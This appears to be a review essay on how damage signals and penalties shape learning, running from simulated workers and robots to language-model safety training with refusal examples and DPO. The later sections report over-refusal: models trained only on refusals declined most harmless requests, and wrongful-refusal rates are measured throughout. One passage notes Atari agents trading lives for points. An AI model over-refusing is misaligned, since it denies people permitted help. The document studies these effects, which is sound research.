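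Shaping can help an agent learn sooner. Wiewiora (2011) proved that an agent with suitable initial estimates makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping rewards. Designers could therefore leave out the shaping rewards and build the warning into the agent's initial estimates. Deer have a similar built-in warning, since they avoid the scent of predators they have never met.

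### Pearce's gradients of well-being

David Pearce's proposal for people and animals resembles adding 11 to every reward. Liljenberg (2024), in *The Painless Future*, reports that Pearce wants to replace the scale from pain to pleasure with one from pleasure to "super pleasure". In the near term, people would have a better average mood and a higher pain threshold, so pain would become an annoyance that still carried useful information. In the long run, only differences between degrees of pleasure would guide behaviour. Pearce (2026) argues that a signal without the unpleasantness could, in principle, perform every function of suffering.

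The policy-gradient formula gives this proposal some support, since the direction of learning depends on the differences between rewards, not their signs. But the change has to preserve every important difference. A higher pain threshold is closer to clipping than to a shift, because injuries below the threshold feel the same as no injury. Pearce cites Jo Cameron as an example of a life without suffering, but Cameron often notices a burn only when she smells it. Her good mood may be like a shift, but her burns suggest that she has also lost some of the differences.

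Pearce proposes preventing burns with a prosthesis that automatically pulls the hand off a hot stove, with a manual override. Brand's experience is a reason to doubt this approach, since one of his most conscientious volunteers disconnected the warning system when it got in the way of a repair. A withdrawal reflex also would not protect a joint that wears out slowly.

The new scale may also be too narrow to mark serious harm. If the worst injuries felt only slightly less pleasant than an ordinary afternoon, people might not treat them as urgent. Pearce expects future pleasures to far exceed today's, which would leave room for larger drops. Whether people would react to a large drop in bliss as quickly as they react to pain is an open question that cannot be settled by the arithmetic of rewards.

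Gwern Branwen raises a related objection in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, asking whether a mind with only positive experiences would feel nothing when its plan failed, or a kind of "meta-pain". In reinforcement learning, such a mind could at least correct itself. If it expects 12 points and receives 1, the prediction error of −11 lowers its estimate of the plan, even though the expected and actual rewards are both positive. Branwen's objection is stronger against a mind that enjoys whatever its plan requires, since a failing plan would not reduce its reward, whereas Pearce's gradients are meant to respond to what actually happens.

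If feelings work like rewards measured against a baseline, however, raising all of them might not make people happier for long. Psychologists call a similar tendency the hedonic treadmill, in which people return to their usual level of well-being after good or bad events. Pearce wants to change that usual level through genetics, rather than give people better experiences that they would adapt to.

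### Whether the sign of a reward matters morally

Tomasik argues that today's reinforcement learning agents deserve a very small amount of moral concern because they share some of the processes behind animal welfare. One of his suggestions is to train them with rewards instead of punishments, as some trainers do with dogs and horses, though he questions whether this would help.

Tomasik's doubt comes from the effect of adding a constant to every reward. If an agent has a fixed lifespan and its rewards are all zero or negative, adding a large enough constant makes them all positive without changing how the agent behaves. It seems absurd to Tomasik that this change could turn suffering into happiness, especially since a computer stores negative numbers as just another string of zeros and ones. He quotes Schubert's observation that a robot with shifted rewards would still yell for help when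 injured, so its pain would not seem to have gone away.

One possible reply is that an experience is bad if the agent would rather have no experience at all. On this view the sign of a reward can matter, because an agent that can end its life will try to do so if its rewards are negative and try to survive if they are positive. Tomasik finds this unconvincing because a person who knew exactly when they would die would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure, and because a simple agent has no concept of death.

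He prefers to define bad experiences as those an agent tries to escape and avoid in future, and good ones as those it seeks. This fits the relief problem, since injury has to be something the agent wants to get away from. But many actions fit both descriptions. A program that balances a pole behaves the same whether it is seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. Animal brains may offer a clearer distinction if they use partly separate signals for reward and punishment, but a standard learning program combines both in a single number.

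Tomasik also considers whether pain feels different from pleasure because of the other mental processes that accompany it. Fear, guilt and a burned finger are all unpleasant, but in different ways. A simple program has few such processes, so this idea is of little use in deciding whether the pole balancer suffers. He concludes that people should be cautious about running vast numbers of these programs, perhaps even when all their rewards are positive.

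Identical behaviour does not guarantee identical experience, but this objection does not explain why adding a constant to every reward would change the experience. The objection is stronger for people because, as Tomasik notes, depressed people behave differently from happy ones, whereas the pole balancer acts the same after a constant is added to its rewards. Raising a person's mood therefore changes more than adding a constant to an agent's rewards does, so Pearce cannot assume that people would still protect themselves as well.

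## Simulated bodies and robots with and without a damage signal

Maass ran each of 2,000 simulated floor layers through a whole career both with and without a damage signal from the knee.

### Floor layers who can and cannot feel their knees

Each career starts at age 16 and ends by 65. Every year the worker divides their time among eight kinds of work. Laying floors produces 100 points of output and puts a load of 90 on the knee, laying carpet produces 90 with a load of 75, and spreading screed produces 75 with a load of 55. Worn knees lose the deep bend that kneeling requires, so output falls. The career ends early if no mix of work reaches half of a healthy worker's output. The program draws each knee's resistance to wear at random and never reveals it to the worker.

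The damage signal measures how much each kind of work hurt the worker that year. It is stronger for heavier work and for a more worn knee. The worker then picks the most productive mix of work that keeps total pain under a fixed limit. Maass therefore uses the signal to restrict the worker's choices and does not subtract it from the output as a penalty. The rule for choosing stays the same, as in a network with fixed weights, and only the worker's record of what hurt can change.

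Without the damage signal, simulated workers lasted until age 55.2 on average. They kept loading a failing knee, as people with Charcot joints do. Workers who felt the signal but remembered only the latest year's work lasted until 56.2 at best. Those who also remembered how earlier work had felt lasted until 59.6, and their career output rose from 33.7 to 36.1. Of the 2,000 knees, 69 per cent gained working years and none lost any. The other 31 per cent would have reached 65 anyway. The frailest third gained about 6.4 years, compared with an average of 4.4 for all knees.

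Memory matters so much because the signal stops when the work that causes it stops. The workers treat a task as painless if they have no record of it hurting. When laying floors hurts too much, a worker switches to laying carpet, which is the most productive alternative but only slightly gentler. A worker without memory soon loses the record that floors hurt and goes back to them, on average 6.6 times in a career. Workers with memory never went back. They spent 36 per cent of their last five working years on the gentlest tasks, compared with 1 per cent for workers who felt the signal but forgot it.

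Maass also simulated workers who felt nothing but spared their knees from the first day. They lasted until 61.5, longer than the workers who felt and remembered, but produced less (34.4), presumably because they also spared knees that would have held up. Maass does not consider this a fair comparison, because a new worker wouldn't know which work is gentle, but it is relevant to whether an agent needs a damage signal at all. Workers following a fixed rule that Maass fitted to 500 other knees produced more than the workers who felt damage (37.0 against 36.1). In this trade, knowledge from other bodies can evidently replace the signal, as doctors' rules partly replace pain for people with CIP.

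A limit on kneeling can also replace the signal. When Maass capped everyone's kneeling time at the level measured in real floor layers, workers with the signal and memory lost about a year compared with workers who felt nothing. Maass objects that real floor layers kneel only that much because their knees hurt, so the cap lets workers who feel nothing benefit from other people's pain. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison, but an employer could still impose the cap.

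The size of the benefit also depends on how fast knees wear. With the mildest wear Maass tried, only a quarter of the knees gained any years. The main setting is probably too harsh, since 43.5 per cent of the simulated workers with signal and memory lost their trade. In a large register of Swedish construction workers, about 18.5 per cent received a disability pension.

### Why trained agents gain so little from the signal

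Maass also trained neural networks to do the floor layer's job, each over roughly 20,000 simulated careers, and then fixed their weights. Adding the signal extended these agents' working lives by only 0.65 years and slightly lowered their output, because they had already learned to spare their knees.

The same paper gives a simpler example of the effect. An agent's life lasts up to 100 steps. Heavy work earns 1 point a step and light work earns 0.75. Heavy work is harmless until about step 50, after which each step of it does damage, and ten such steps end the agent's life. An agent with no information about the damage does heavy work until it fails at step 60, earning 60 points. With a signal that marks when the damage starts, it can switch to light work just in time and earn another 30 points over the remaining 40 steps.

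If every body starts taking damage at step 50, a trained agent can learn to switch at step 60 and earn 90 points with or without the damage signal. If damage can start at any step from 0 to 100, no fixed schedule suits every body. The signal then adds about 28 points for an agent with no prior knowledge and about 10 for a trained one. How useful the signal looks therefore depends on how much the agent knew beforehand.

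Maass tested whether the signal helps a trained agent more when the damage is unfamiliar by training agents on mild wear and then moving them to the harsher setting. The signal's benefit rose only from 0.65 to 0.81 years. The harsher wear still affected the same joint and came from the same tasks, so the agents' caution remained useful. A new kind of hazard would be a more demanding test.

### Robots with visible and hidden weaknesses

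Maass applied the same approach to three kinds of machine. A care robot lifts patients until it loses its safety certification. A rover drives until its parts wear out. The third kind is a fleet of field machines, each with a hidden defect that makes one of eight kinds of work dangerous for it. After its third incident, a field machine is permanently out of service.

| | Floor layer (age at end of career) | Care robot (months) | Rover (months) | Fleet machine (months) |
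|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 55.2 | 52 | 120 | 75 |
| No signal, cautious from the start | 61.5 | 168 | 301 | 86 |
| Signal without lasting memory | 56.2 | 323 | 316 | 76 |
| Signal and memory | 59.6 | 289 | 318 | 100 (the maximum) |

The care robot gained the most from the damage signal, which multiplied its service life by six. Adding memory shortened that life by 34 months. The robot can calculate from its motor readings how much strain any task would cause, including tasks it hasn't tried, so remembering which tasks had strained it only made it more cautious than necessary.

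The rover gained little beyond the benefit of driving more gently, which accounted for 181 of the 196 extra months. Its wear follows directly from the load, and in most cases the order in which its parts wear was already fixed in the first month.

In the fleet, general caution helped only slightly, because a machine that did less of everything still did some of the work that was dangerous for it. The damage signal was almost useless unless the machine also had memory, which let it avoid the dangerous work after its first incident instead of returning to it.

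Maass concludes that a damage signal pays only where the threat varies unpredictably between individuals, is cheap to avoid and is costly to ignore. For the fleet, part of this condition can be written as an inequality. If p is the monthly chance of an incident before the first one, p⁺ is the chance afterwards if the machine keeps doing the same work, and L is the cost of an incident, then switching to safer work is worthwhile when the monthly earnings lost by switching are less than

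(p⁺ − p) × L

Suppose the chance of an incident rises from 1 to 14 per cent and each incident loses 20 points. Switching to safer work then prevents an average loss of 0.13 × 20 = 2.6 points a month. The switch is worthwhile if the safer work earns 2 points less, but not if it earns 5 less. The fourteenfold rise is realistic, because Maass took it from records of hard-drive failures. The rest of the fleet's economy is invented to meet the condition.

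The condition also fits the injuries of people with CIP fairly well. A parent can warn a child that a hot stove burns everyone, but can't tell the child how much load their ankle can take that day.

### Keeping the signal but deleting the penalty

The fleet allows a more direct test of penalties, because its trained agents could read the damage signal and also lost reward when it was high. Maass removed one part of the setup at a time. Agents lost 15 per cent of their machines with the full setup, 55 per cent without the signal, and 53 per cent without memory. Without the penalty they lost 9 per cent, which is not reliably different from 15.

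These agents did not need a separate penalty because a machine out of service earns nothing more. To isolate the penalty's effect, Maass let machines stay in service after any number of incidents. Agents without the penalty then gave each machine about 15 per cent more of the work that had injured it than of other work. With the penalty, the excess was about 3 per cent. So the agents could detect the damage, but without the penalty they largely stopped avoiding it once it no longer took machines out of service.

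The results for floor layers are contradictory. In one set of trained agents, deleting the penalty raised the share who lost their trade from 1.8 to 9.7 per cent, about as much as deleting the signal did. Elsewhere in the same paper, Maass says the penalty had no effect in that trade. The fleet is better evidence because Maass could remove each part there without another part taking over its role.

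Even in the fleet, memory was hard to remove completely. A different training method produced agents that had no memory module but still kept every machine in service. They could see their own previous action, so an agent that had just avoided a kind of work could use that information to avoid it again.

### Evolved damage sensors

*Evolving Afferent Architectures* (Maass, Janzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to find what the signal should respond to, whereas the designers decided this in Maass's other study. It simulates a bricklayer's knee with 64 sensors. Each sensor responds to its own mixture of stress, strain and shear, and fires when that mixture passes a threshold. Its output then fades gradually. A weighted average of the sensors' outputs gives one risk signal between 0 and 1.

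An agent then learns how hard to work. It receives the risk signal, and its reward falls when either the signal or the actual damage rises. Over 20 generations, an evolutionary search tries many sensor settings, trains an agent with each, and keeps the settings whose agents work well with little damage.

The evolved sensors produced an average signal of 0.18, compared with 0.49 for sensors designed by hand, which Maass and colleagues call a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency. But a lower signal is only an improvement if the knee is also safer, since sensors that fail to detect danger would also produce a low signal. The agents' performance on the task is more informative. They scored an average of 0.166 with all parts in place, 0.012 with hand-designed sensors, and −0.024 with no risk signal.

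The agents without the risk signal still received direct feedback about damage. Their poor score therefore suggests that an early warning is useful in addition to a penalty for damage, but it is not evidence about agents that have neither. Removing another part, which compares the knee's movement with how a healthy knee would move, gave the clearest result on damage. In later life, damage stayed near zero in agents with this part but reached about 4 on the same scale in agents without it.

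The trained agents also worked less hard as the knee aged, with average intensity falling by 18 per cent between ages 20 and 80 (the paper's conclusion gives 23 per cent). Nobody instructed them to do this, but the rewards favoured it. The agent chooses only how hard to work, so the study can't show whether evolved sensors would help a robot find a different way of doing a task.

### Robots that pull away

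Maass and colleagues note that engineers have mostly used artificial damage sensors to trigger reflexes or other protective reactions. They cite examples including an electronic component that behaves like a nociceptor and a robot pain model built from simulated nerve cells. An electronic skin, a thin sheet of touch sensors, can extend such a reflex over a robot's whole surface.

It is easy to see that a robot arm's reflex works when the arm pulls away from a sharp object, but harder to show that the reflex makes the arm last longer. A fast withdrawal may make the robot drop what it is holding or swing the arm into something else, and a reflex does not prevent a bearing from slowly wearing out. To find out whether the reflex reduces damage, engineers would have to run the same robot on the same tasks with the reflex on and off, and compare the number of repairs.

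Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, modelled a body with 32 parts and injured one of them. Receptors in the injured part triggered a withdrawal reflex. They also slowed the whole body, which stood in for the effect of felt pain. When Balduzzi removed the receptors, the body stopped withdrawing in response to the injury and lost more tissue.

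Removing only the slowing left the reflex working and reduced tissue loss, because slowing everything down had also weakened the withdrawal. In this model, a reflex protects a body that does not "mind" the injury. People with pain asymbolia do much worse, but Balduzzi points out that they often fail to withdraw, so the model matches their condition only loosely.

### An agent that learns how much injuries should hurt

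Balduzzi set the strength of the slowing by hand in that first experiment but had the body learn it in the next. Activity now gathered energy but also strained the injury, and repairing tissue used energy. The program adjusted two numbers, one for how much an injury slowed the injured part and one for how much it slowed the rest of the body. Both started at zero, and the program changed them in whatever direction left the body with more energy and healthier tissue.

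The body learned to guard the injured part and to rest as a whole, and it lost less tissue than an untrained body. It learned to rest more strongly when repairs required more energy. Balduzzi interprets this to mean that an injury comes to hurt in proportion to the burden it places on the body. That interpretation, unlike the reduction in tissue loss, depends on a larger theory of what makes experiences good or bad.

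This body received no separate penalty for injury, but its score fell whenever it lost tissue or energy, so it only had to learn how to respond to damage. Balduzzi also tried a score that rewarded the body's overall responsiveness, which the body could raise directly by changing its own sensitivity. With this score, it learned to become more active when injured. This worked briefly, but the body soon ran out of energy and lost the tissue.

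Even with the original score, strong sensitivity was not always best. When Balduzzi lowered the normal energy level to as little as half, all ten simulated bodies learned to rest less after an injury when they were hungrier. This meant they lost more tissue but could keep gathering energy. A fixed penalty for damage would not allow for this trade-off unless the reward also penalized running out of energy.

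These are small models, with ten random versions of each. The training program could calculate exactly how each change in sensitivity would affect the tissue, but a real robot would have to estimate this from experience, which means damaging itself.

### Fear of what comes before a catastrophe

An agent can learn from a penalty and later forget what it learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrate this with deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and learn from a store of recent experiences. Once such a network reliably avoids a catastrophe, newer, safer experiences replace the old catastrophes in the store. The network's estimates can then drift until it makes the same mistake again. According to Lipton and colleagues, a larger penalty does not help, because it disappears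 from the store as well.

After the network stopped encountering the danger, its latest training changed its habit, whereas the dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show the problem. A player walks left or right along a slope and earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes past the top. An ordinary network soon learns to turn back before the edge, but with more training it starts walking right wherever it is, and falls.

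Their solution, which they call intrinsic fear, adds a second network that keeps every dangerous experience permanently. It learns to tell the last few moments before a catastrophe from safer moments, and gives each situation s a danger score F(s) between 0 and 1. When the first network updates its estimate for an action, it aims for

reward + best estimated value of the next situation − λ × F(next situation)

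where λ sets the strength of the fear. In the slope game λ was 40, so a step into a situation with a danger score of 0.5 lost 20 points. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games.

The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. When the agents had to balance a pole on a cart, some runs failed because the danger score rose only five steps before the fall, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues then counted the last 20 steps before a fall as dangerous, and the agents did far better than ordinary ones. Replaying past catastrophes to the ordinary network more often did not improve it.

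Results on three Atari games were more mixed. In *Asteroids*, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ordinary agents scored nothing in several thousand games, while agents with intrinsic fear improved quickly. In *Seaquest*, agents with intrinsic fear scored higher but died about as often as the others. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned to trade lives for points. With λ at only 0.5, the fear penalty was probably too small to prevent this.

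The comparison also changes two things at once, because the fearful agents lost λ points both for the catastrophe and for approaching it, while the ordinary agents apparently lost only their future rewards. The pole experiment is better evidence for the early warning's effect, because the penalty stayed in place and only the warning's timing changed.

Lipton and colleagues prove that mild fear lowers an agent's reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. When each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in dangerous situations, a fear penalty of strength λ lowers the average reward by at most λε. If ε is 2 per cent and λ is 0.5, the loss is at most 0.01. If λ is 40, the limit rises to 0.8, which is most of the reward the agent can get, so the guarantee is of little use for strong fear.

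The danger score affects only how the first network learns. Once engineers stop updating that network's weights, the score has no further effect, unlike the signal from a floor layer's knee.

Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, prevents forgetting more drastically, with an agent that learns only from aversive signals. The agent starts with every action allowed. It permanently rules out any action that brings an aversive signal, then any that leads to a situation with no allowed actions left. Ameloot compares this with ordinary learning on a choice between a safe action that always earns 1 point and a risky one that alternates between earning 5 points 800 times in a row and losing 10 points 800 times in a row. The risky action loses 2.5 points on average, but an ordinary learner that gives recent results a fixed weight keeps switching between favoring and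 avoiding it. Ameloot's agent drops it after the first loss. However, a single false alarm can make the agent permanently rule out a useful action.

### Learning rewards and punishments separately

Most reinforcement learning agents add rewards and penalties into one number. In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) proposed MaxPain, an algorithm that learns them separately and combines them only when choosing an action. According to *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, one reason to learn them separately is that an agent could then limit its losses, instead of letting later gains make up for any amount of damage.

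The two halves of MaxPain also estimate future outcomes differently. Suppose a robot approaches a doorway where it can go straight on safely or turn into the wall and lose 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.9. An ordinary learner values the doorway by the best action available there, so the possible collision does not affect the value. The punishment half of MaxPain uses the worst action, so it values the doorway at −10, the step before it at −9 and the step before that at −8.1. Because the penalty spreads outwards from the wall, the robot tends to keep its distance. This should help a robot that still makes mistakes, but it could also keep a skilled robot out of a narrow doorway that it could pass through safely.

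In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) trained agents in a small maze with reward alone or punishment alone. The agent that earned 1 point at the goal and lost nothing for collisions took shortcuts. The agent that only lost 0.1 points for each collision learned to stay well away from obstacles but had no reason to go anywhere. Their new version of MaxPain lets the reward and punishment halves influence each other during learning.

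The new version of MaxPain was tested in three mazes on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. Reaching the goal earned 5 points, and each collision subtracted 0.5. An ordinary deep Q-network, which learned from the combined reward, took the longest routes and collided most often. Another single-reward method collided much less but took roundabout routes. An earlier version of MaxPain, from *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024), reduced collisions quickly at first, but its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze. The new version learned a little more slowly but was steadier.

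All four robots received the same penalty, so the test compares ways of using a penalty, not the effect of having one. It shows that how well the same penalty protects a robot can depend on the learning method.

Both versions of MaxPain also had few bad experiences to learn from, because a robot that avoids walls rarely hits them. The 2024 version therefore introduced separate stores for experiences relevant to reward and to punishment. Wang and Uchibe found that separate stores sped up learning and reduced collisions in a larger maze without a robot. Agents with a single store often went back to taking risky shortcuts when the two halves influenced each other strongly.

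The new version's lead over the earlier one is less certain than its lead over the ordinary network. Wang and Uchibe tuned the new version's settings on these tasks but used settings from earlier work for two of the methods they compared it with, and they ran each method only five times.

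## Language models trained without penalties

Most of a language model's training involves no penalties. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Training raises the probability of whichever token came next, regardless of whether the text is harmless or explains how to build a bomb.

Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. This stage has no penalties either, because the model only imitates the examples. To teach it to refuse a dangerous request, developers pair the request with a polite refusal and train the model to reproduce the refusal.

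### Where penalties enter

Preference training is often the first stage with anything like a penalty. Each question comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. If an answer's ratio is its probability now divided by its probability under the frozen copy, training increases

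log(ratio of the chosen answer) − log(ratio of the rejected answer)

The training loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. If the chosen answer becomes half as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the gap is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. The loss falls even though the model has become less likely to give the chosen answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A popular method called GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer counts as about +1.7 and each wrong one as about −0.6. Training then makes the wrong answers less likely, so a score of 0 acts as a penalty. The same is true of any below-average reward when training subtracts a baseline.

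If all 16 answers are wrong, however, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Waste Mistakes* that every answer was wrong in nearly 45 per cent of groups early in the training of one of Meta's Llama models, and in about 35 per cent at the end. They then penalised wrong answers more heavily the more confident the model was in them, which improved its maths scores.

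Imitation also makes bad answers less likely, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens, like those of an agent's actions, add up to 1. Suppose a model completing "2 + 2 =" gives "4" a probability of 50 per cent, "5" 30 per cent and "3" 20 per cent. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive how one update changes the score behind each token. On a relative scale, rewarding "4" raises its score by 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and lowers the scores of "5" by 0.15 and "3" by 0.10. Penalising "5" lowers its score by 0.21 and raises the scores of "4" by 0.15 and "3" by 0.06.

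Rewarding an answer lowers the probability of every alternative, including other good answers. When an answer is penalized, the probability it loses goes mostly to answers that were already likely.

### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues tested the two halves of this signal separately. They trained two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 maths problems. The models generated eight answers to each problem in every round. One version of each model learned only from its correct answers, and another only from its incorrect ones. They then gave the models many attempts at each test problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Success in one attempt measures accuracy, while success in 256 attempts also depends on how varied the answers are.

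The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved on three benchmarks. PPO is a standard method that learns from both kinds of answer.

| | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
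| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Learning only from mistakes made the model almost as accurate as learning from both successes and mistakes, and its answers stayed as varied as before. Learning only from successes also improved accuracy, but the model kept repeating the solutions it had found, so with 256 attempts it solved fewer problems than before training. The AIME figures are the least reliable because the test has only 30 problems.

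The second model, Qwen3-4B, can either reason at length or answer directly, and Zhu and colleagues trained it to answer directly. Rewarding correct answers alone did not improve it, but penalising incorrect answers alone raised its score on MATH to 94.0 per cent with one attempt per problem. It already scored 94.5 per cent when reasoning at length, so the penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

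Training on correct answers alone closely resembles rejection sampling, in which a model writes many answers, a checker discards the bad ones, and the model is trained on the rest. Repeated rounds would probably narrow a model's answers in the same way.

Penalties alone work less well when the model can rarely solve the problems to begin with, because ruling out one wrong answer helps little if its other likely answers are also wrong. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a set of maths problems, Qwen improved from 40.8 per cent to 68.7 when trained on incorrect answers only, 70.3 on correct answers only and 71.0 on both. On logic puzzles that it could almost never solve, it stayed at 1.5 per cent when trained on incorrect answers only, but reached 24.8 on correct answers only and 42.6 on both. Llama showed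 the same pattern on the puzzles.

Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works only in areas where a model is already strong. However, Llama, which they count as weak at maths, did slightly better at it when trained only on incorrect answers (36.9 per cent) than when trained only on correct ones (35.7 per cent).

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (December 2025), Tang, Zhan and colleagues found that learning only from correct answers, or only from incorrect ones, can harm a model. They tested three kinds of model: one specialised in maths, one with only general pretraining, and one that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. The maths model improved with either signal alone, though less than with both. The imitation-trained model got worse with either one alone. The general model began to guess instead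 of working problems out when it learned only from correct answers. When it learned only from incorrect answers, it eventually wrote garbled text, because each penalty moved probability away from likely tokens towards irrelevant ones.

Tang and colleagues varied the balance between the two signals in the maths model, which did best on new problems when correct answers were weighted half as much as incorrect ones. Zhu and colleagues had cut the weight of correct answers to a tenth and also got good results, so the best balance probably depends on the model and the task.

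Learning from mistakes is especially attractive when nobody can confirm that an answer is right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes every available test may be wrong too. On three sets of programming problems, between a fifth and two thirds of the answers that passed the public tests were wrong, yet standard training rewards them.

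Their method, published in November 2026, penalises failing answers and gives passing ones no reward. The penalty fades once a failing answer becomes less likely than it was before training. The method still uses some positive information, because it multiplies the penalty by the share of the group's answers that passed and so ignores questions on which every answer failed.

With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved an average of 52.9 per cent of problems across five benchmarks after this negative-only training, compared with 48.9 per cent after GRPO and 46.9 per cent before either. But most people want a program that works the first time, and GRPO was much better for that. On CodeContests, one of the programming benchmarks, the model solved 37.2 per cent of problems in one attempt after GRPO and 26.9 per cent after negative-only training. With 512 attempts, it solved 48.5 per cent after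 GRPO and 67.0 per cent after negative-only training.

All these experiments measure reasoning, not harm. A harmful answer can be correct, such as accurate instructions for making a poison, and a checker that tests only for correctness would reward it. Refusing also differs from solving a puzzle, because most chatbots can easily write a refusal and the difficulty is in giving one in the right cases.

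### Learning to refuse from good examples

A few good examples can teach a model to refuse most harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. That share was often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of toxic requests.

But the examples have to include dangerous situations. *HazardArena* (2026) reports tests of π0, a model that controls a robot by following written instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on safe tasks alone, the robot completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the hazardous ones. On one of its best tasks, handing things to a baby, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time when the instruction was safe and 82 per cent when it was not. Adding examples of refusal to the training reduced hazardous completions to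 0.4 per cent, while the robot still completed 47.4 per cent of the safe tasks.

Neither version received a penalty, so the large improvement came entirely from imitation. The robot remained as capable as before at safe tasks, so clumsiness is unlikely to explain its failures at dangerous ones.

Training on refusals alone makes models refuse too much. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models only on refusals. Within 30 training steps, all five refused more than 80 per cent of harmless requests. When the researchers added ordinary helpful answers to the training data, the best versions refused 90 to 93 per cent of harmful requests and 14 to 23 per cent of harmless ones.

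The source of the helpful answers also matters. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares answers from an existing collection with answers that the model wrote and a checker approved, a form of rejection sampling. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, using the model's own answers reduced wrongful refusals from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent under one training recipe and from 25.2 to 4.4 per cent under another.

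Models can also learn from their own refusals. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), models trained on refusals they had written themselves gave harmful answers 4.5 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 11.5 per cent with another method, which used the same prompts but taught the model only an opening line about thinking of safety first. Rejection sampling therefore seems to work better for refusals than for difficult maths, perhaps because a safe model needs only one good way to decline.

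*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports that models trained to disagree with descriptions of bad character traits kept more of their general knowledge than models trained to agree with descriptions of good ones. Both were similarly resistant to attempts to extract harmful answers. The result is not evidence for penalties, because the models learned to disagree by imitation. The training text described bad behaviour, and the models copied someone objecting to it.

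### Adding rejected answers

Researchers can test what penalties add by taking a model that has learned from good examples and training it further with rejected ones. Zbib and colleagues did this with DPO. For harmful requests, the rejected answer was a harmful reply, and for harmless requests it was a refusal. For the four models they measured directly, the table gives results before any of this training, after training on good examples, and after DPO.

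| | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 → 92.4 → 89.5 | 8.3 → 18.6 → 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1 → 92.8 → 86.1 | 9.5 → 22.6 → 17.9 |
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2 → 92.3 → 88.1 | 19.4 → 16.5 → 16.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6 → 92.8 → 96.2 | 10.6 → 22.0 → 31.3 |

Most of the improvement came from good examples. DPO then made three of the four models less likely to refuse requests in general, and the fourth more likely to. None improved on both measures.

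These figures measure refusals, and a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. In a sample of answers that the researchers read, 44 replies to harmful requests contained no effective refusal, and 25 of these were harmful. The other 19 were muddled, redirected the user to something safe, or refused while giving part of the information.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. Adding DPO raised the share of safe responses on one set of requests from 86 to 94 per cent, but it also raised wrongful refusals on another set from 8 to 19 per cent. In Hausa, a West African language, DPO instead reduced wrongful refusals. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found that a model trained on 3,000 good examples refused 40.5 per cent of harmless requests, while one trained on 10,000 examples,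 many of them uncorrected machine translations, refused 24.5 per cent. DPO lowered both rates to 11 per cent.

The Hausa study cannot show whether penalties reduce harm, because every version of the model refused every harmful request. Even the untrained version did, mostly because it could hardly write Hausa. DPO also undid most of the improvement in the model's Hausa. An AI judge rated about 95 per cent of the refusals as poor Hausa after DPO, compared with 55 per cent after training on the larger set of good examples alone. Lemofouet and colleagues blame the DPO objective, which rewards the gap between two answers rather than the quality of either.

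*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts in Brazil to make a small Portuguese-language model safer with DPO, and the same weakness may explain why they failed. In training, the model learned to separate chosen from rejected answers perfectly, but the answers it wrote on its own did not change. Fine-tuning it on good examples did make it safer.

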